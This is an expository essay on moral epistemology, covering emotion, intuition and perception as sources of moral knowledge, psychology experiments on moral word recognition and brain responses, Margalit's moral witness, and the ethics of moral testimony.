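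Hutton's other argument concerns moral conversions, in which an experience leads someone to a moral belief that conflicts with their existing ones. As a young man, Leo Tolstoy believed that capital punishment could be justified if it served human progress. Then he watched an execution in Paris. He wrote that when he saw the head part from the body and heard it thump into the box, he understood that no theory of progress could justify the act.

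Tolstoy had always known that guillotines cut off heads. If a friend had reminded him of this during an argument about progress, it would have been a weak objection. So if the execution had merely drawn his attention to the facts, he should have gone on applying his theory to them. Hutton concludes that Tolstoy must also have been in some state with moral content, and thinks it was an emotion.

A defender of the inferential account can reply, as with Alice and her neighbours, that Tolstoy already had a less explicit belief about the value of life. Hutton finds it ad hoc to insist that every convert held the new view all along. But the reply is more believable for Tolstoy than Hutton allows, since nearly everyone already has some objection to killing.

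### Emotions as experiences of value

Hutton's *Moral Experience* develops the case for emotion with an example from Richard Werner (not Preston Werner). Fred is a utilitarian, so he thinks the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. He has considered the objection that this would permit slavery in some circumstances, and has decided that slavery would be justified in those rare cases. Then he watches *Roots*, a 1977 television series about slavery in America, and gives up utilitarianism because slavery is obviously wrong.

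Hutton argues that Fred's moral experience consists of his emotions, because this best explains three observations. Anyone who watched the series in Fred's position would feel strong emotions, such as horror and anguish. If we imagine Fred watching without these emotions, he no longer seems to have a moral experience. And if he had the emotions without perceiving any scenes of slavery, he would still have a moral experience.

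Reiland used Norma's empathy to explain why we needn't suppose that she sees wrongness. Hutton thinks such feelings can themselves reveal that something is wrong. When you are angry with someone, what she did seems like an offence to you. This gives you a reason to believe that it was one, unless you have reason to distrust your anger. Robert Cowan defends a similar view, on which a feeling of guilt can directly justify the belief that you have done wrong. The theory requires only that emotions justify beliefs in a similar way to perceptions, not that they are perceptions.

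On this theory, an emotion is *fitting* when its object has the property the emotion presents it as having. Guilt, for example, is fitting only if you have done something wrong and are to blame for it. Virtuous people tend to have fitting emotions because of their upbringing and how they have lived since. Hutton notes that McDowell himself wrote of a "training of feelings", and suspects that McDowell and others may have been using "perception" as a metaphor.

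Hutton also argues that emotion explains the patterns of attention that interest Vance and Werner. When an emotion begins, its object captures your attention, and you notice more details, which may then change the emotion. For example, you start to get angry at an insult, look at the speaker more closely, notice her wry smile and realise that she was teasing you. If Hutton is right, Joan may notice the woman with the bags because she has already begun to feel concern for her.

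### Misplaced emotions

Emotions often don't fit the situations that prompt them. People feel disgust at harmless sexual preferences and anger at those who have done them no harm. When an emotion conflicts with a belief, the conflict alone is no guide to which we should trust. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn wrongly believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but rightly feels guilty at the thought of doing so. Väyrynen gives the opposite case, in which someone still feels disgust at affection between two men despite correctly believing that it isn't wrong. The two conflicts could feel much the same to the people experiencing them.

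Hutton again answers that people can filter out many of their errors by responding to defeaters. Suppose that 60 of a person's 100 angry reactions are fitting and 40 are not. She disregards her anger whenever she notices a warning sign, such as tiredness or envy. If she notices one in 35 of the 40 unfitting cases and in 5 of the 60 fitting ones, she trusts her anger 60 times and is right 55 times, or in about 92 per cent of those cases. But suppose most of her mistakes come from a prejudice that everyone around her shares, so that she notices a warning sign in only 10 of the 40 unfitting cases. She then trusts her anger 85 times and is still right 55 times, or in about 65 per cent of those cases.

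These numbers are invented, but they show that the filter works only as well as her ability to recognise her own errors. The filter also doesn't explain how she came to have so many fitting reactions. Hutton relies on good upbringing to explain that, but Faraci's question about how perception comes to track wrongness applies to upbringing too.

### Whether emotions need reasons of their own

A further objection is that emotions seem to need reasons in a way that perceptions do not. Nobody asks for your reasons for seeing a cat on the mat, but if you say you are angry with a colleague, people may well ask why. You might answer that he took credit for your work. Critics argue that this fact justifies your belief that he wronged you, and that your anger adds no further evidence.

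Cowan accepts that emotions respond to reasons, but denies that this prevents them from justifying beliefs directly. One argument for his view is that these reasons can be non-moral facts. If you are angry that your colleague took credit for your work, your reason is, at least on a neutral description, a non-moral fact. You could know it and still wonder whether he had wronged you, just as Fred knew a great deal about slavery and still thought it could be justified. Your anger may make the fact appear to you as a wrong.

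This reply gives emotion a role but doesn't treat it as equal to sight. When someone challenges your anger, you have to defend it by talking about what your colleague did and why it matters. If you can't defend it, your continued anger is weak support for your belief. Emotion is therefore most useful as an early sign that something is wrong, which you then need to examine. For example, a person who watches a surgeon amputate a leg may feel horror, as Tolstoy did. She can tell that one horror is a better guide than the other only by thinking about what each man is doing and why.

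### Intuition as an intellectual seeming

Intuitionists look for a starting point that depends on neither the senses nor the emotions. W. D. Ross, who wrote in the first half of the twentieth century, held that some moral principles are self-evident, including that we should keep our promises and avoid harming others. He meant that a mature person who understands such a principle can know it is true without proof, as she can with an axiom of arithmetic. He didn't think that these principles are obvious to everyone or that infants know them.

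Ross called these principles *prima facie* duties because each counts in favour of an act but others can outweigh it. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and see an injured stranger on the way. You can know that both the promise and the injury matter, but Ross thought you can usually only judge, not know, which matters more in a particular case. He cited Aristotle's remark that the judgement rests with perception. So even a leading intuitionist relied on something like McDowell's sensitivity to judge particular cases.

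Huemer treats an intuition as a mental state that comes before belief. Things seem a certain way to us before we reason about them, and reasoning could never begin without these appearances. An appearance is an intuition if it results from thinking about a claim rather than from perception, memory or introspection. For example, when we think about it, it seems impossible for something to be blue and yellow all over, and it seems wrong to torture someone for fun.

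Wodak attributes to Huemer the argument that such seemings must be able to justify beliefs. When people believe a moral claim because it seems true to them, their belief is based on that seeming. If seemings can't justify beliefs, then no belief based on one is justified. Huemer adds that many objections to intuition themselves rely on how things seem to the objector.

The argument shows that we can't reject all seemings without losing a great deal else, but not which moral seemings to trust. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher who relied on intuition himself, required that self-evident principles be clear, consistent with one another and accepted by experts. He concluded that the rules of common-sense morality fail this test and that only some very abstract principles pass it. Intuitions also depend on upbringing as much as emotions do, and some philosophers think that moral intuitions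 are emotions. On that view, torture seems wrong because you feel something when you think about it.

### Moral knowledge without a scene

Perception can't be the only source of moral knowledge if people have such knowledge where there is nothing to perceive. Most people who read Harman's example of a surgeon who cuts up a healthy man to save five patients know that this would be wrong, though they have never seen it happen. Readers of novels also recognise the cruelty of characters who never existed.

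Wodak uses such cases against McGrath, who defends moral perception by ruling out the alternatives. She argues that the observer who sees the adult strike a child in the parking lot must know by either perception or inference that the act was wrong, and that the observer doesn't know it by inference. Wodak replies that these two options leave out intuition. If McGrath is right about inference, he argues, we should turn to intuitionism, which can more easily explain what people know about thought experiments. Anyone who only reads about the parking lot in McGrath's paper judges the act just as readily as the observer does.

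Fred's case is awkward for the perceptual account in a similar way. He was watching actors portray slavery in *Roots*, so if seeing that something is wrong requires a real wrong, he didn't see one. Hutton says that readers who think this matters can replace Fred with an eighteenth-century utilitarian who witnesses slavery at first hand. The emotional account doesn't have this difficulty, because people can feel horror at a memory or a story as well as at a scene in front of them.

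McGrath can reply that she claims only that *some* moral knowledge is perceptual. People can know about some wrongs that nobody perceives, as with the reported hit-and-run, and still know about others by perception, so the objection does not refute her conclusion. But the perceptual account was attractive partly because it seemed to explain moral knowledge without a special source. If its defenders need intuition or emotion to explain moral knowledge in imagined cases, and the same capacity would also work in the parking lot, they have to show what perceiving wrongness adds there.

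The rival accounts also have trouble explaining some cases. Huemer's intuitions come from thinking about a claim, whereas the observer in the parking lot seems to react to what she sees. An intuitionist has to say that seeing the blow makes her think about it and that the thought then strikes her as true, which is hard to distinguish from Väyrynen's quick habitual inference. The emotional account has to explain people who judge that a tax fraud is wrong but feel nothing. Hutton thinks he can explain these cases. The people judging might, for example, be applying a belief they formed earlier, when they did feel something.

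A reader of McGrath's paper knows that it would be wrong for an adult to strike a child in that way, but only the observer knows that this adult has wronged this child. She needs her senses to know that the blow happened, even if she knows through emotion or intuition that it was wrong.

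## What experiments on human observers show

To find out whether perception does more than supply the non-moral facts, psychologists have tested whether it is especially responsive to moral matters. Their best-known experiments used printed words, because experimenters can match words for length and familiarity and precisely control how long each one stays on a screen.

### Moral words at the edge of awareness

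Gantman and Van Bavel (2014), in *The moral pop-out effect*, briefly showed people strings of letters and asked whether each string was a word. Some words were moral, such as "kill", "should" and "just". Others, such as "die", "could" and "even", were not moral but matched the moral words in length and in how often people use them. Participants recognised the moral words more often, but only when the strings stayed on screen for about 40 to 60 milliseconds. With less time they could hardly read anything, and with more they could read nearly everything. The words also differed in how pleasant, extreme and emotionally arousing people found them, but these differences did not explain the result.

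Gantman and Van Bavel think that a word needs less visual input to reach awareness if it bears on something the reader cares about. They tested this idea in *Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception* (2016). If unresolved injustice makes people care more about morality, it should also increase the advantage of moral words. In one experiment, 79 students looked at photographs of eleven wanted murderers, with the word "arrested" written across either two or eight of the faces. In another, 85 students read an invented newspaper story about a homeless man who chased a mugger and died when the mugger stabbed him. They learned that the killer was either in prison or still free. Both groups then did the word task, with these results for displays near the edge of awareness:

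| What the students had learned | Moral words recognised | Non-moral words recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Most murderers still free | 61% | 53% |
| Most murderers arrested | 65% | 62% |
| Killer still free | 79% | 69% |
| Killer in prison | 71% | 66% |

The advantage of moral words is clear in both experiments, but the influence of injustice is much less certain. The main test of that influence gave a z-score of 1.94 in the first experiment and 1.93 in the second, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. A narrower test in the second experiment, limited to the 40–60 millisecond displays, gave 2.02. Gantman and Van Bavel also added 40 students to the first experiment after analysing results from the first 39, which makes a chance finding more likely.

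### Clothing words pop out too

Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas?*, accepted that the effect occurs and reproduced it with a longer list of moral words, but argued that it arises because related words make one another easier to retrieve from memory, an explanation Toribio later adopted. The moral words, such as "law", "crime", "guilty" and "jail", were related to one another, whereas the words on the other list, such as "steel", "tired" and "house", were not.

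If this is right, any group of related words should have the same advantage. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with words for clothing, such as "robe" and "slippers", and then for transport, such as "car" and "passenger". People recognised both kinds more often than unrelated words, so the advantage for moral words doesn't show that human vision is specially tuned to morality.

The argument continued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, where Gantman and Van Bavel proposed in *Moral Perception* (2015) that human perception is "preferentially attuned to moral content". Firestone and Scholl replied with *"Moral Perception" Reflects Neither Morality Nor Perception* (2016), and Gantman and Van Bavel answered with *See for Yourself* (2016). Across their publications, Gantman and Van Bavel have raised several objections to the memory explanation. One is that Firestone and Scholl did not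 randomly assign people to the moral, clothing and transport experiments, and merely judged that the results looked alike. Another is that "kill" and "just" have much less meaning in common than two items of clothing do, so similar results might have different causes.

Gantman and Van Bavel also report that moral words had an advantage on the very first trial, before any earlier word could have made them easier to retrieve. They found this only among students who had seen that most of the murderers were free, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. The result also seems to rest on a statistical model of how the advantage changed over the session. If seeing some words starts to make related ones easier to retrieve within the first few trials, and the benefit then levels off, such a model could wrongly show an advantage at the start.

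Gantman and Van Bavel add that easier retrieval should help at every display time, whereas their effect appeared only near the edge of awareness. This is limited evidence against retrieval, because at the shortest times people had little visual information to match with a memory, and at the longest they were already right about 90 per cent of the time, which left little room for improvement. They concede that their method cannot fully separate seeing a word from having it readily available in memory.

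The clothing result means that the advantage for moral words is no longer good evidence of a special visual sensitivity to morality, though it doesn't prove that memory explains the whole advantage. A better experiment would compare moral words with other words that are just as closely related to one another, or show each person only one word. Even then, the result would be about how people respond to words. Showing someone the word "kill" doesn't show them a wrong act, and the moral list also included "innocent" and "religion". A person must also know what any of these words means before responding to it as moral.

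### Gossip and dark rooms

In a 2011 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, which Toribio discusses, people saw photographs of strangers with neutral expressions and learned gossip about them. The researchers then showed each eye a different picture, so that people saw one picture for a few seconds and then the other, an effect known as binocular rivalry. Faces that people had associated with bad behaviour, such as lying or stealing, stayed visible for longer.

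Toribio thinks a general tendency to attend to and remember negative information explains this finding. Testing her explanation would require pairing faces with negative facts unrelated to social conduct, and she knows of no experiment that has done so. The finding is also doubtful because Stein and colleagues (2017) failed to reproduce it in *No Impact of Affective Person Knowledge on Visual Awareness*. In any case, the people in the photographs were not doing anything wrong, and any difference between the faces came from what the viewers had heard about them.

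Some experiments seemed to show that guilt changes how bright the world looks. People who had recalled doing something unethical gave a room a lower brightness rating than people who had recalled an ethical act. Firestone and Scholl (2014) argued in *"Top-Down" Effects Where None Should Be Found* that this cannot be an effect on vision. Firestone (2019) explains their test in *Précis of "Cognition does not affect perception"* with an old mistake about El Greco. Some people supposed that he painted elongated figures because astigmatism stretched everything he saw, but his canvas would have looked stretched too, so the two distortions would have cancelled out.

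Firestone and Scholl repeated the guilt experiment but asked people to match the room to one of several grey patches instead of giving a number. If guilt had made everything look darker, the patches would have looked darker too, and guilty people should have chosen the same patch as people who did not feel guilty. They still chose darker ones. Guilt apparently affected how people answered, not how the room looked.

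### Illusions of causation

De Freitas and Alvarez (2018), in *Your Visual System Provides All the Information You Need to Make Moral Judgments about Generic Visual Events*, studied events instead of words or faces, which brings their work closer to Harman's example of the burning cat. They showed people an ambiguous collision between cars that ended with someone injured. When they changed parts of the display that had no bearing on the accident, they altered whether one event seemed to cause the next, and people's moral judgements changed too. The effect depended on millisecond differences in the timing of these parts, and it disappeared when the experimenters interfered with motion processing.

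This is better evidence about moral perception than the word experiments provide. People seem to see, rather than infer, that one thing makes another move in a collision, and here that visual impression affected whom they blamed. But the inferential account predicts the same result. On that account, observers see that this car caused the injury and combine that premise with a belief about causing injuries. If an illusion changes the premise, the verdict should change too. The paper's title is therefore too strong. Viewers could see from the display what had happened to the injured person, but they still needed some way of knowing that it was bad.

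### How early the brain responds

Electrodes on the scalp can record changes in the brain's electrical activity to within a few milliseconds. Decety and Cacioppo (2012), in *The Speed of Morality*, used this method while people watched short scenes of deliberate and accidental harm. Activity differed between the two after about 62 milliseconds in a region on the right side of the brain that helps people interpret what others are doing. Differences followed at about 122 milliseconds in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and at about 182 milliseconds in part of the prefrontal cortex. (Researchers can time such signals much more accurately than they can locate them, especially when they come from deep in the brain.)

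The earliest figure is surprising, because signals from the eyes have only just reached the visual cortex by then. Scenes of deliberate and accidental harm also tend to differ in posture and movement, and the brain might have been responding to those differences. Firestone describes a way to check for this. An earlier study had found that Black faces looked darker than white faces of equal average brightness, supposedly because race influenced viewers. He and Scholl blurred the pictures until many viewers thought both faces were the same race, and those viewers still judged one to be darker. Researchers could similarly distort scenes of harm until nobody could tell what was happening, and see whether the early difference remained.

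Even if the early response is to intention, that isn't the same as responding to wrongness. A surgeon who deliberately cuts a patient usually does nothing wrong, and a careless driver may wrong a pedestrian he never meant to hit.

Some researchers have avoided the problem of visible differences by changing only what people know. *The Role of Emotions in Moral Judgments* describes an experiment in which 26 people saw neutral faces in harmful, helpful or neutral contexts. Brain activity appeared to differ between harmful and helpful contexts after only 80 to 120 milliseconds. But this difference depended on the context the experimenters supplied, so it doesn't show that anyone could see a wrong in the face.

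What a person cares about may also affect early responses. According to *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing*, moral words produced a larger early response than neutral words only in people who gave more weight to preventing harm and caring for others. These people did not differ reliably from the others in their response to disgusting words, so the result doesn't just reflect a stronger reaction to everything unpleasant. It is equally consistent with moral concerns shaping attention and with a habit of thought acquired through practice.

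*Automatic detection of moral information* (2026) reports an experiment that tested whether such responses are automatic by measuring how the brain reacts when a rare item interrupts a series of common ones. Rare immoral items produced an early response, but rare moral items produced only a later one, which immoral items also produced. The size of the early response did not depend on whether the items mattered to the participants' task. This suggests that people can register immoral material without trying to, although they may be reacting to bad things in general, since moral items produced no early response.

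It is also unclear how much of the early activity is specific to morality. *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations* describes a common interpretation in which a response at about 200 milliseconds reflects emotion and attention, and later responses reflect evaluation. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* reports a larger response to morally charged words at that point and cites this as support for the pop-out effect. The study did not find the larger late response to morally unacceptable words that other studies had reported.

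### Why speed is weak evidence

When people read short stories, morally unacceptable acts and factual errors both produced a larger brain response about 200 milliseconds after the crucial word. The factual errors then produced a further response at about 320 milliseconds. Readers detect a factual error by comparing what the words mean with what they already know, rather than by seeing that the sentence is false, and they do this within a third of a second. So a moral response that is equally fast and effortless could also depend on stored beliefs.

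Brain recordings from the word-recognition task show a similar order. Activity differed between words and non-words after about 200 milliseconds, and between moral and non-moral words about 100 milliseconds later. The researchers concluded that the moral difference arises after the first stage of perception but before later memory processing. But people can start retrieving a word's meaning within 300 milliseconds.

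Defenders of the perceptual account can fairly cite these findings against the view that all moral judgement is slow and deliberate. But in Väyrynen's version of the inferential account, the inference is habitual and unnoticed, so finding that the response takes 100 milliseconds instead of 300 would not refute it.

### A better test

Supervenience makes it difficult to design a decisive experiment, because a wrong act and an innocent one always differ in some non-moral way too. If participants can see that difference, their brains may be responding to it and not to the wrongness. If they cannot see it and the experimenter has to tell them about it, their response depends on what they were told. Comparing responses to the two acts therefore cannot by itself show that anyone perceives wrongness.

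Adaptation is a more promising method. If you stare at a waterfall and then look at the rocks beside it, the rocks seem to drift upwards. Rolfs, Dambacher and Cavanagh (2013), in *Visual Adaptation of the Perception of Causality*, found a similar effect for causation. After people had watched many collisions in which one disc launched another, they were less likely to see an ambiguous event as a launch, but only if it appeared at the same place on the retina as the collisions had. If they had just grown tired of concluding that one disc had moved another, the effect should have occurred wherever the event appeared.

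In a moral version, people would watch many different-looking wrongs, such as thefts, shoves and cheating at cards, always in the same part of their visual field, and then judge an ambiguous act. Suppose the act seemed less wrong than usual, but only in that part of the visual field, and watching equally unpleasant accidents had no such effect. This would be hard to explain as habitual inference, because a conclusion about right and wrong has no position on the retina. We could conclude less from a negative result, since adaptation to complex things such as faces often carries over to other positions. A positive result would not show that people see wrongness accurately, because someone with badly mistaken moral views might adapt in the same way to innocent acts.

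## What a witness knows and can pass on

A moral witness, in Avishai Margalit's sense, has usually suffered the wrong she reports, whereas people in these experiments looked at words, faces and colliding cars on a screen, and nobody was harmed. Margalit introduces the idea with the Russian poet Anna Akhmatova, who spent seventeen months queuing outside a Leningrad prison during Stalin's terror. When a woman behind her, lips blue with cold, whispered one day, "Can you describe this?", Akhmatova said she could.

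For Margalit, a moral witness must have first-hand knowledge of suffering that an evil power has inflicted. A person who survives a flood doesn't qualify, because no evil power caused the suffering, and neither does a person who leaks a wicked plan before anyone carries it out, because the plan has not yet made anyone suffer. The central case is a victim, but Margalit allows that some onlookers also qualify. He mentions a nun in Istanbul who watched the massacre of the Armenians from her window and reported it at great risk to herself.

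For Margalit, a moral witness must be in danger, either because she belongs to the group under attack or because she is recording what happens to it. She must also have a moral purpose. Curzio Malaparte, a war correspondent on the Nazi side, probably took some risk in keeping his diary, and he described atrocities vividly in his book *Kaputt*. Margalit disqualifies him because he seems more amused than disturbed by what he saw.

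A moral witness hopes that somewhere, now or later, a moral community will listen to her. Even this modest hope is hard to keep up under a regime that looks invincible. Victor Klemperer, who kept a diary of his daily life under the Nazis, may have expected no reader but himself. Margalit thinks that would be enough, provided Klemperer hoped his future self would still have a moral outlook.

### What the witness knows

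A historian may know far more facts about a concentration camp than a survivor. Margalit cites Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz and observed that many ordinary inmates did not know where in Europe they were. Levi thought the best historians of the camps had been political prisoners, who lived in better conditions than the Jews, stayed longer and occasionally got hold of paper and documents.

Margalit accepts this and says that the moral witness is better at "telling it like it felt". A seismograph records an earthquake accurately, but its record doesn't show what it is like to be in one. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge, gained through direct experience, knowledge by acquaintance, as opposed to knowledge by description. The novelist Franz Werfel had only knowledge by description of the Armenians' suffering when he wrote *The Forty Days of Musa Dagh* about them, after meeting refugees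 in Damascus. According to Margalit, Werfel would not have been a witness to their suffering even if he had written the book after the Nazis began to persecute him.

Knowing what suffering was like may also help someone judge how grave a wrong was. Suppose a historian knows that guards kept prisoners awake for five nights, but she has never missed more than one night's sleep. She may badly underestimate what the prisoners went through, and a survivor could correct her. But on the inferential account, the survivor has only given her a better premise about suffering. A sailor who stays awake through a five-day storm also learns what such exhaustion is like, even though nobody has wronged him.

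The sailor's experience isn't quite the same, because a storm can't humiliate anyone, and part of what the prisoners felt came from knowing that other people were doing this to them on purpose. So the experience of being wronged can include an awareness of another person's contempt, which is closer to a moral fact than tiredness is. But people sometimes feel humiliated when nobody has slighted them, and a victim who has always been told that she deserves no better may not feel humiliated. How serious a wrong was can also depend on how many people it affected and who planned it, and the historian may know more about both.

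Margalit himself does not credit the witness with a special moral sense. He says the word "moral" refers to what she testifies about, and that we should judge her truthfulness as we judge any eyewitness's. Her particular achievement is to make the evil intelligible to people who were not there. He compares this to Wittgenstein's remark that the history of a ritual of human sacrifice does not explain why the ritual strikes us as deep and sinister. Explaining that takes a description that connects the victims' experience with something in our own. The Polish-Jewish writer Ida Fink achieved this by describing the moments before and after a horror, but not the horror itself.

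### Gaita's nun

The philosopher Raimond Gaita thinks people can also learn a moral truth by watching how someone behaves. *Raimond Gaita's Nun and Unconditional Love* (Cordner, 2025) quotes his account of working in a psychiatric hospital as a student in the 1960s, with patients whom the doctors considered incurable. Their families had long since stopped visiting, and the staff often treated them brutishly. A few devoted psychiatrists insisted on the patients' inalienable dignity, and Gaita agreed with them. When a nun came to the ward, the way she spoke to the patients, her expressions and how she held her body made him realise that he and those psychiatrists had been condescending. They had sincerely said the patients were their equals, but in their hearts they had not believed it.

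An argument for the patients' equality would have been little use to Gaita, since he already accepted the conclusion. Asked what he means by calling them our equals, he says he can only answer that the quality of the nun's love proved that they should be treated without condescension. *The Moral Philosophy of Raimond Gaita and Some Questions of Method* (2009) calls this "enacted witness", because the nun showed the patients' worth in how she acted and did not assert it. (Robert Sparrow has since drawn on Gaita to argue against moral machines.)

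Cordner thinks "equals" is a misleading word for what Gaita learned, because it suggests that Gaita had a fixed standard of human worth and discovered that the patients met it. But Gaita says the encounter transformed *him*. If the patients were precious even though they might have lost everything that gives sense to other people's lives, then his own deepest value did not depend on those things either.

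A sceptic can reply that the nun changed Gaita's attitude without giving him evidence. He saw someone treat the patients lovingly and came to feel that they deserved it. Jeff McMahan makes a related criticism of a later book, in which Gaita describes a "groundless" conception of individuality formed from our attachments. McMahan objects that this seems to make moral status something we confer on one another by caring, when it should rest on some objective feature of our nature.

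Cordner rejects both options. He borrows Erich Fromm's description of a child who finds himself loved "because I am". The child feels that his mother's love affirms a value he already has, not one that her love creates or that he has earned through his qualities. This may describe the child's experience well, but the sceptic wants to know whether the experience is accurate. Gaita recognises a similar difficulty with parents who love a vicious adult child. He thinks their love would look like mere parental partiality if saints had not also loved terrible criminals. Cordner doubts that parental love depends on saints in this way.

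Because the nun's love is unconditional, it is also poor evidence of the patients' worth. A thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature because it would differ if the temperature did. The nun would presumably have behaved the same way whatever the patients were like. Gaita could answer that all human beings have this worth, so there is no difference for her to detect. He may be right, but then her love can't be what shows that everyone has it.

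She did give Gaita good evidence about himself and the psychiatrists. Until he saw how she talked to the patients, he had nothing to compare his own manner with and had not noticed that it was condescending. Like the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example, he discovered a fault in how he had been regarding other people. Someone could have told him about it, but he might well not have believed them.

### The puzzle of moral deference

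More often, people learn about wrongs because someone tells them. You can take a stranger's word that the last train leaves at 11.40, but you seem to make some kind of mistake if you take her word that eating meat is wrong without asking why. Sarah McGrath discusses this in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), where deference is "pure" if the hearer gets a moral verdict without any reasons for it and believes it only because the speaker does.

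In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) asks how it could be odd to trust someone else's moral verdict if you would gain knowledge by doing so. One answer is that there is no moral knowledge to gain. But that would mean we should stop making moral judgements altogether, whereas people usually think you should make up your own mind. Another answer is that moral experts are hard to identify. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* similarly suggests that moral deference seems suspicious for the same reason as deferring to someone whose judgement is no better than yours. Hills replies to such worries that general doubts about whether moral judgement is reliable apply to your own too, so they give you no reason to prefer it.

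Sometimes the other person is clearly a better judge. The philosopher Karen Jones describes Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but can recognise only blatant examples. When women he knows call certain men sexist, he often can't see why, even after they explain. Jones thinks he should believe them anyway. Hills agrees that deferring can be acceptable for children and for adults like Peter who have good reason to distrust their own judgement.

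She thinks it still seems less than ideal because a verdict doesn't usually bring moral understanding. Understanding why an act is wrong takes six abilities. You need to be able to follow someone else's explanation and give one in your own words. You also need to be able to work out from the reasons that the act is wrong and, if you know that it is wrong, identify the reasons. The last two abilities are doing each of these things for similar new cases. People usually acquire such abilities through practice, just as they learn to ride a bicycle.

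Understanding helps people judge new cases, and Hills thinks it also affects the moral worth of what they do. If a shopkeeper gives his customers the right change only because someone told him it was right, he does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, so Hills thinks his act lacks moral worth. Julia Markovits disagrees, because a patient who takes a medicine on her doctor's recommendation seems to act for a good reason. Hills answers that the doctor responds to evidence about the medicine while the patient responds only to the doctor, and that Markovits's view makes it hard to draw this distinction.

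Paulina Sliwa, in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that moral testimony poses a special problem. She argues that the standard examples seem odd for other reasons. Someone who has to ask whether it is wrong to kill innocent people is alarming because he doesn't already know, but he is right to believe the answer. In other examples, the question is controversial or the person asking has an ulterior motive. Everyday moral advice seems much less strange. If you are too angry with your sister to tell whether you have treated her fairly, it is sensible to ask a friend and believe the answer.

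Sliwa is convincing about knowledge, and Hills can accept most of what she says about it, since Hills also thinks testimony can pass on moral knowledge. They still disagree about whether someone who is content with the verdict alone has missed something. Errol Lord, in *Knowing the Normative World* (2026), thinks such a person has, but he describes the loss differently. In his view, direct access to a moral fact gives "appreciative knowledge", which enables someone to respond fittingly to that fact. Deference can give knowledge, but not of this kind. Similarly, you might learn from a critic that a painting is beautiful without being in a position to appreciate its beauty.

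Lord calls himself a moderate optimist because he thinks there is no general rule against deferring, but that deference is always deficient in this respect. He says the same about many forms of inference, so someone who infers that an act is wrong may lack what the deferential hearer lacks. His main example of direct access is vision, which is open to all the objections to the claim that we can see wrongness. But a philosopher who thinks we become aware of wrongs through emotion could keep appreciative knowledge and drop the part about vision. Philosophers also dispute whether we need direct access to respond fittingly. Wodak (2021), in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, points out that if approving of something on another person's word is not defective, it becomes harder to explain why deference seems fishy.

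### A cruel prison

Suppose Marta spent a year in a prison that Tom knows nothing about, and she tells him that the regime there was cruel. If she is honest and a good judge of such things, then on Sliwa's view Tom can now know that it was cruel, just as he could know from her that the prison had three floors. Since "cruel" is usually taken to describe as well as condemn, he also learns, roughly, that the guards made prisoners suffer and either wanted to or didn't care. He would have learned less if she had said only that the regime was wrong.

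Tom knows enough to sign a petition, but he does not understand why the prison was cruel. Marta explains that the guards woke everyone every hour at night, although nobody could have escaped, and made the prisoners thank them for it. Tom now has testimony about reasons, which *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* (Jones and Schroeter, 2014) distinguishes from accepting on someone's say-so that an act is wrong. He can follow Marta's explanation and repeat it in his own words.

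Marta could ask Tom about other cases to find out whether he has the rest of Hills's abilities. In one, nurses wake a patient every hour after a head injury to check that he is all right. In another, prisoners sleep well, but the guards burn their letters from home for amusement. If Tom says that the nurses are cruel and the guards aren't, he has learned a rule about waking people up and missed the point of her explanation, so they need to keep talking. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of understanding when it is cooperative rather than merely deferential. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, likewise distinguishes transmitting second-hand knowledge from what she calls propagation, teaching that gives the learner first-hand knowledge.

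Then Marta tells him how she used to lie awake listening for boots in the corridor, so that she got no rest even between wakings. Tom is horrified. Lord would presumably say that Tom still lacks direct access to the cruelty of that prison, because he has only her word for what happened there. Tom does rely on Marta to know that the guards really treated her this way. But once he imagines the nights she describes, he may recognise for himself that treating people like that is cruel, just as Milona's toddler recognised in memory that pushing another child into the mud was wrong.

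If this is right, Tom can appreciate much of what was wrong with the prison without having been there. He still can't know by acquaintance what it was like for Marta. He has to imagine it from his own bad nights, which nobody inflicted on him, so he may be less horrified than he ought to be.

### Three parts of a witness's authority

A moving story can also be false. In 1995 a man calling himself Binjamin Wilkomirski published *Fragments*, presented as memories of his early childhood in Majdanek and Auschwitz. Critics found it deeply moving. He was Bruno Grosjean, born in Switzerland, and Margalit reports that very few people now believe his story. The Holocaust researcher Israel Gutman, who survived both camps, did not think the falsehood mattered very much, because the man's pain was authentic. Margalit disagrees, because identifying with the victims does not make someone one of them. Readers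 of *Fragments* could correctly judge that such treatment of a child was evil even if they wrongly believed it had happened to the author.

When people trust a witness like Marta, they usually credit her with three things at once:

- **Access to the facts.** She was there, and she knows what the guards did.
- **Moral sensitivity.** She can tell which of those facts matter morally, and how much.
- **Personal standing.** She suffered the wrong, so she can speak as one of its victims, demand an answer from the guards or forgive them.

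Margalit's examples show that a person can have one of these without the others. Malaparte had access to terrible events but, if Margalit is right about him, not much moral sensitivity. Werfel responded with great sensitivity to events he had not witnessed. The historian Josephus saw the Jewish revolt against Rome from both sides and described the victims' suffering as an eyewitness. But Margalit does not count him as a moral witness, because he had betrayed his comrades and gone over to the Romans, and he wrote partly to excuse the Romans. Margalit allows, uneasily, that someone who betrays fellow victims to survive and testify might still be a moral witness.

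The three parts also need different checks. Tom could test Marta's access to the facts by comparing her account with the prison's records and with what other prisoners remember. He could learn about her moral sensitivity by asking her about other cases, particularly any in which her own side ran the prison. Her standing depends on what she suffered, so a historian could not acquire it through research. It gives her a claim to be heard about what the guards deserve, but it does not make her more likely to be right about it.

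Margalit considers the objection that his account creates an "aristocracy of suffering", in which pain gives people a special claim to the truth. He replies that we rely on witnesses for nearly everything we know. Even if you watch fireworks on television, someone has to tell you that they are in Sydney. We often trust a person before we believe any particular thing she says, and we could check only a little of what we are told. He adds that all victims are equally qualified to attest to their suffering, although some convey what it was like much better than others.

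This is a good answer for facts, because Tom has no other way of knowing how Marta spent her nights. It gives less support to her moral judgements, which he can think about for himself. If she said that the guards' children should suffer as she did, he could reject that and still believe everything she had told him about the prison.

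## How a computer could detect moral features

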